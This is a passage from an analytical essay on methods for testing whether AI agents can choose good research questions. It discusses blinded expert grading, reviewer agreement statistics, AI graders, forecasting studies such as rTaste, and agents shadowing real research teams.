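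Testing for rediscovery takes little work because nobody has to carry out the research. A fair human comparison is harder to find, since researchers can't forget the past year. People and agents could instead write down their questions now and wait to compare them with later papers, which would also prevent leakage. Zhong and colleagues intend to keep scoring new proposals this way. But at the present pace, after a year's wait the results would describe models whose successors have eight times the time horizon.

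### Grading questions, then carrying them out

Experts can grade a question as soon as somebody proposes it. People and agents could propose questions in the same field, an editor could rewrite them in the same style, and experts could rate them without knowing who wrote which. A funder would then pay for research on some of the questions. The funder should choose these at random, including from the low-rated questions, or nobody will learn whether the experts gave low ratings to good ones.

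The best-known trial is the pair of studies by Si and colleagues, in which AI ideas lost their lead over human ideas once people carried them out. The researchers' time on those 43 short projects would cost over half a million dollars at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for their experts.

Raters can also score the question separately from the plan for answering it, which comes closest to testing whether finding problems is harder than solving them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI systems with a leading political scientist's published work and found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions. We would expect this pattern if choosing questions were the weaker skill. Published work is a very high bar, though, because it leaves out the ideas that the scientist dropped.

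The main flaw is that experts disagree. Kirgis and colleagues note that in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Rejecting half of the accepted papers can be the same result as disagreeing about a quarter of all decisions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, then each rejects about 12 of the papers that the other accepts.

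More graders help. If half the variation is subjective, two reviewers' scores for the same papers should have a correlation r of about 0.5. The averages of two panels of n reviewers should then have a correlation of

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

which is 0.67 for panels of two and 0.8 for panels of four. If experts agreed about research questions only as well as the art judges did about originality (0.31), it would take nine graders to reach 0.8. These committees judged finished papers, and proposals give reviewers less to go on, so agreement about questions may well be lower. A larger panel also can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as a liking for fashionable topics.

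AI graders would be cheaper but don't yet seem good enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge of freelance work, which the researchers adjusted until its overall acceptance rate for four older systems matched that of human judges. It then accepted far more work from two newer models than human judges did.

This design avoids the basic difficulty better than a fixed test does, because the graders see the question before they have to say what would make it good. Carrying out the idea then shows whether it works, but not whether the question was worth asking. If it fails, the fault may lie with whoever did the work rather than with the idea.

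### Predicting which research will succeed

If models could predict results, researchers could run fewer projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. That could help a team choose between ideas, but the benchmark already defines what counts as success.

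*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as the standard instead. Its model learned to predict which papers would have more impact, even among papers similar in topic, date and authors' institutions, so it had learned more than which subjects are popular. But only questions that somebody has pursued can collect citations. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate model on each researcher's own ratings rather than using a shared standard. This avoids the disagreement between experts but doesn't show which of them is right.

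*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents can judge their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed small experiments, five at a time. They predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. Another agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. The runs cost about $4 per experiment, not including grading.

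The agents' predictions were somewhat better than assuming the usual success rate, but their rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the graders valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, and agents tended to write the obvious ones first. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, while 66% built on the paper and 24% checked its claims.

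AI models gave all the grades, and two of them were also among the six that Kanke tested. No people did the same exercise. Running every experiment is still worth copying, because it shows what an agent would have missed by following its own ranking. This was practical only because each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Questions that take a year to answer would need a different approach.

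### Working beside a real project

An agent could also follow a research team for several months. At each decision, it would see the notes, data and messages the team had at that point and record what it would do next, and the team would decide without seeing its answer. Kanke cites a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues that compares a model's proposed next step in a project with the step the researchers took. The test by Kirgis and colleagues came close to this design, but the experts judged only the agents' finished papers.

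AI companies are well placed to do this because they have the records. They would probably have to set it up deliberately, since a METR assessment cited by Kanke found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at any of four leading companies.

Running this test mostly takes computing for the agent and effort from the team to keep good records. Its main flaw is that the team's choice isn't necessarily right, so an agent that disagrees may have had the better idea. An outside researcher should therefore get the same records and face the same choices. If the outsider agrees with the team only 35% of the time, an agent that agrees 30% of the time is doing nearly as well by this measure. When testing a decision takes few resources, the team could try both options and see which works better.

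This design avoids more of the basic difficulty than the others do, because the decisions come up during the work and nobody has to write a task. But most of these decisions come up within a project the team has already chosen. A team that starts two projects a year provides only two chances a year to compare choices of project, so 100 comparisons in a year would require 50 teams.
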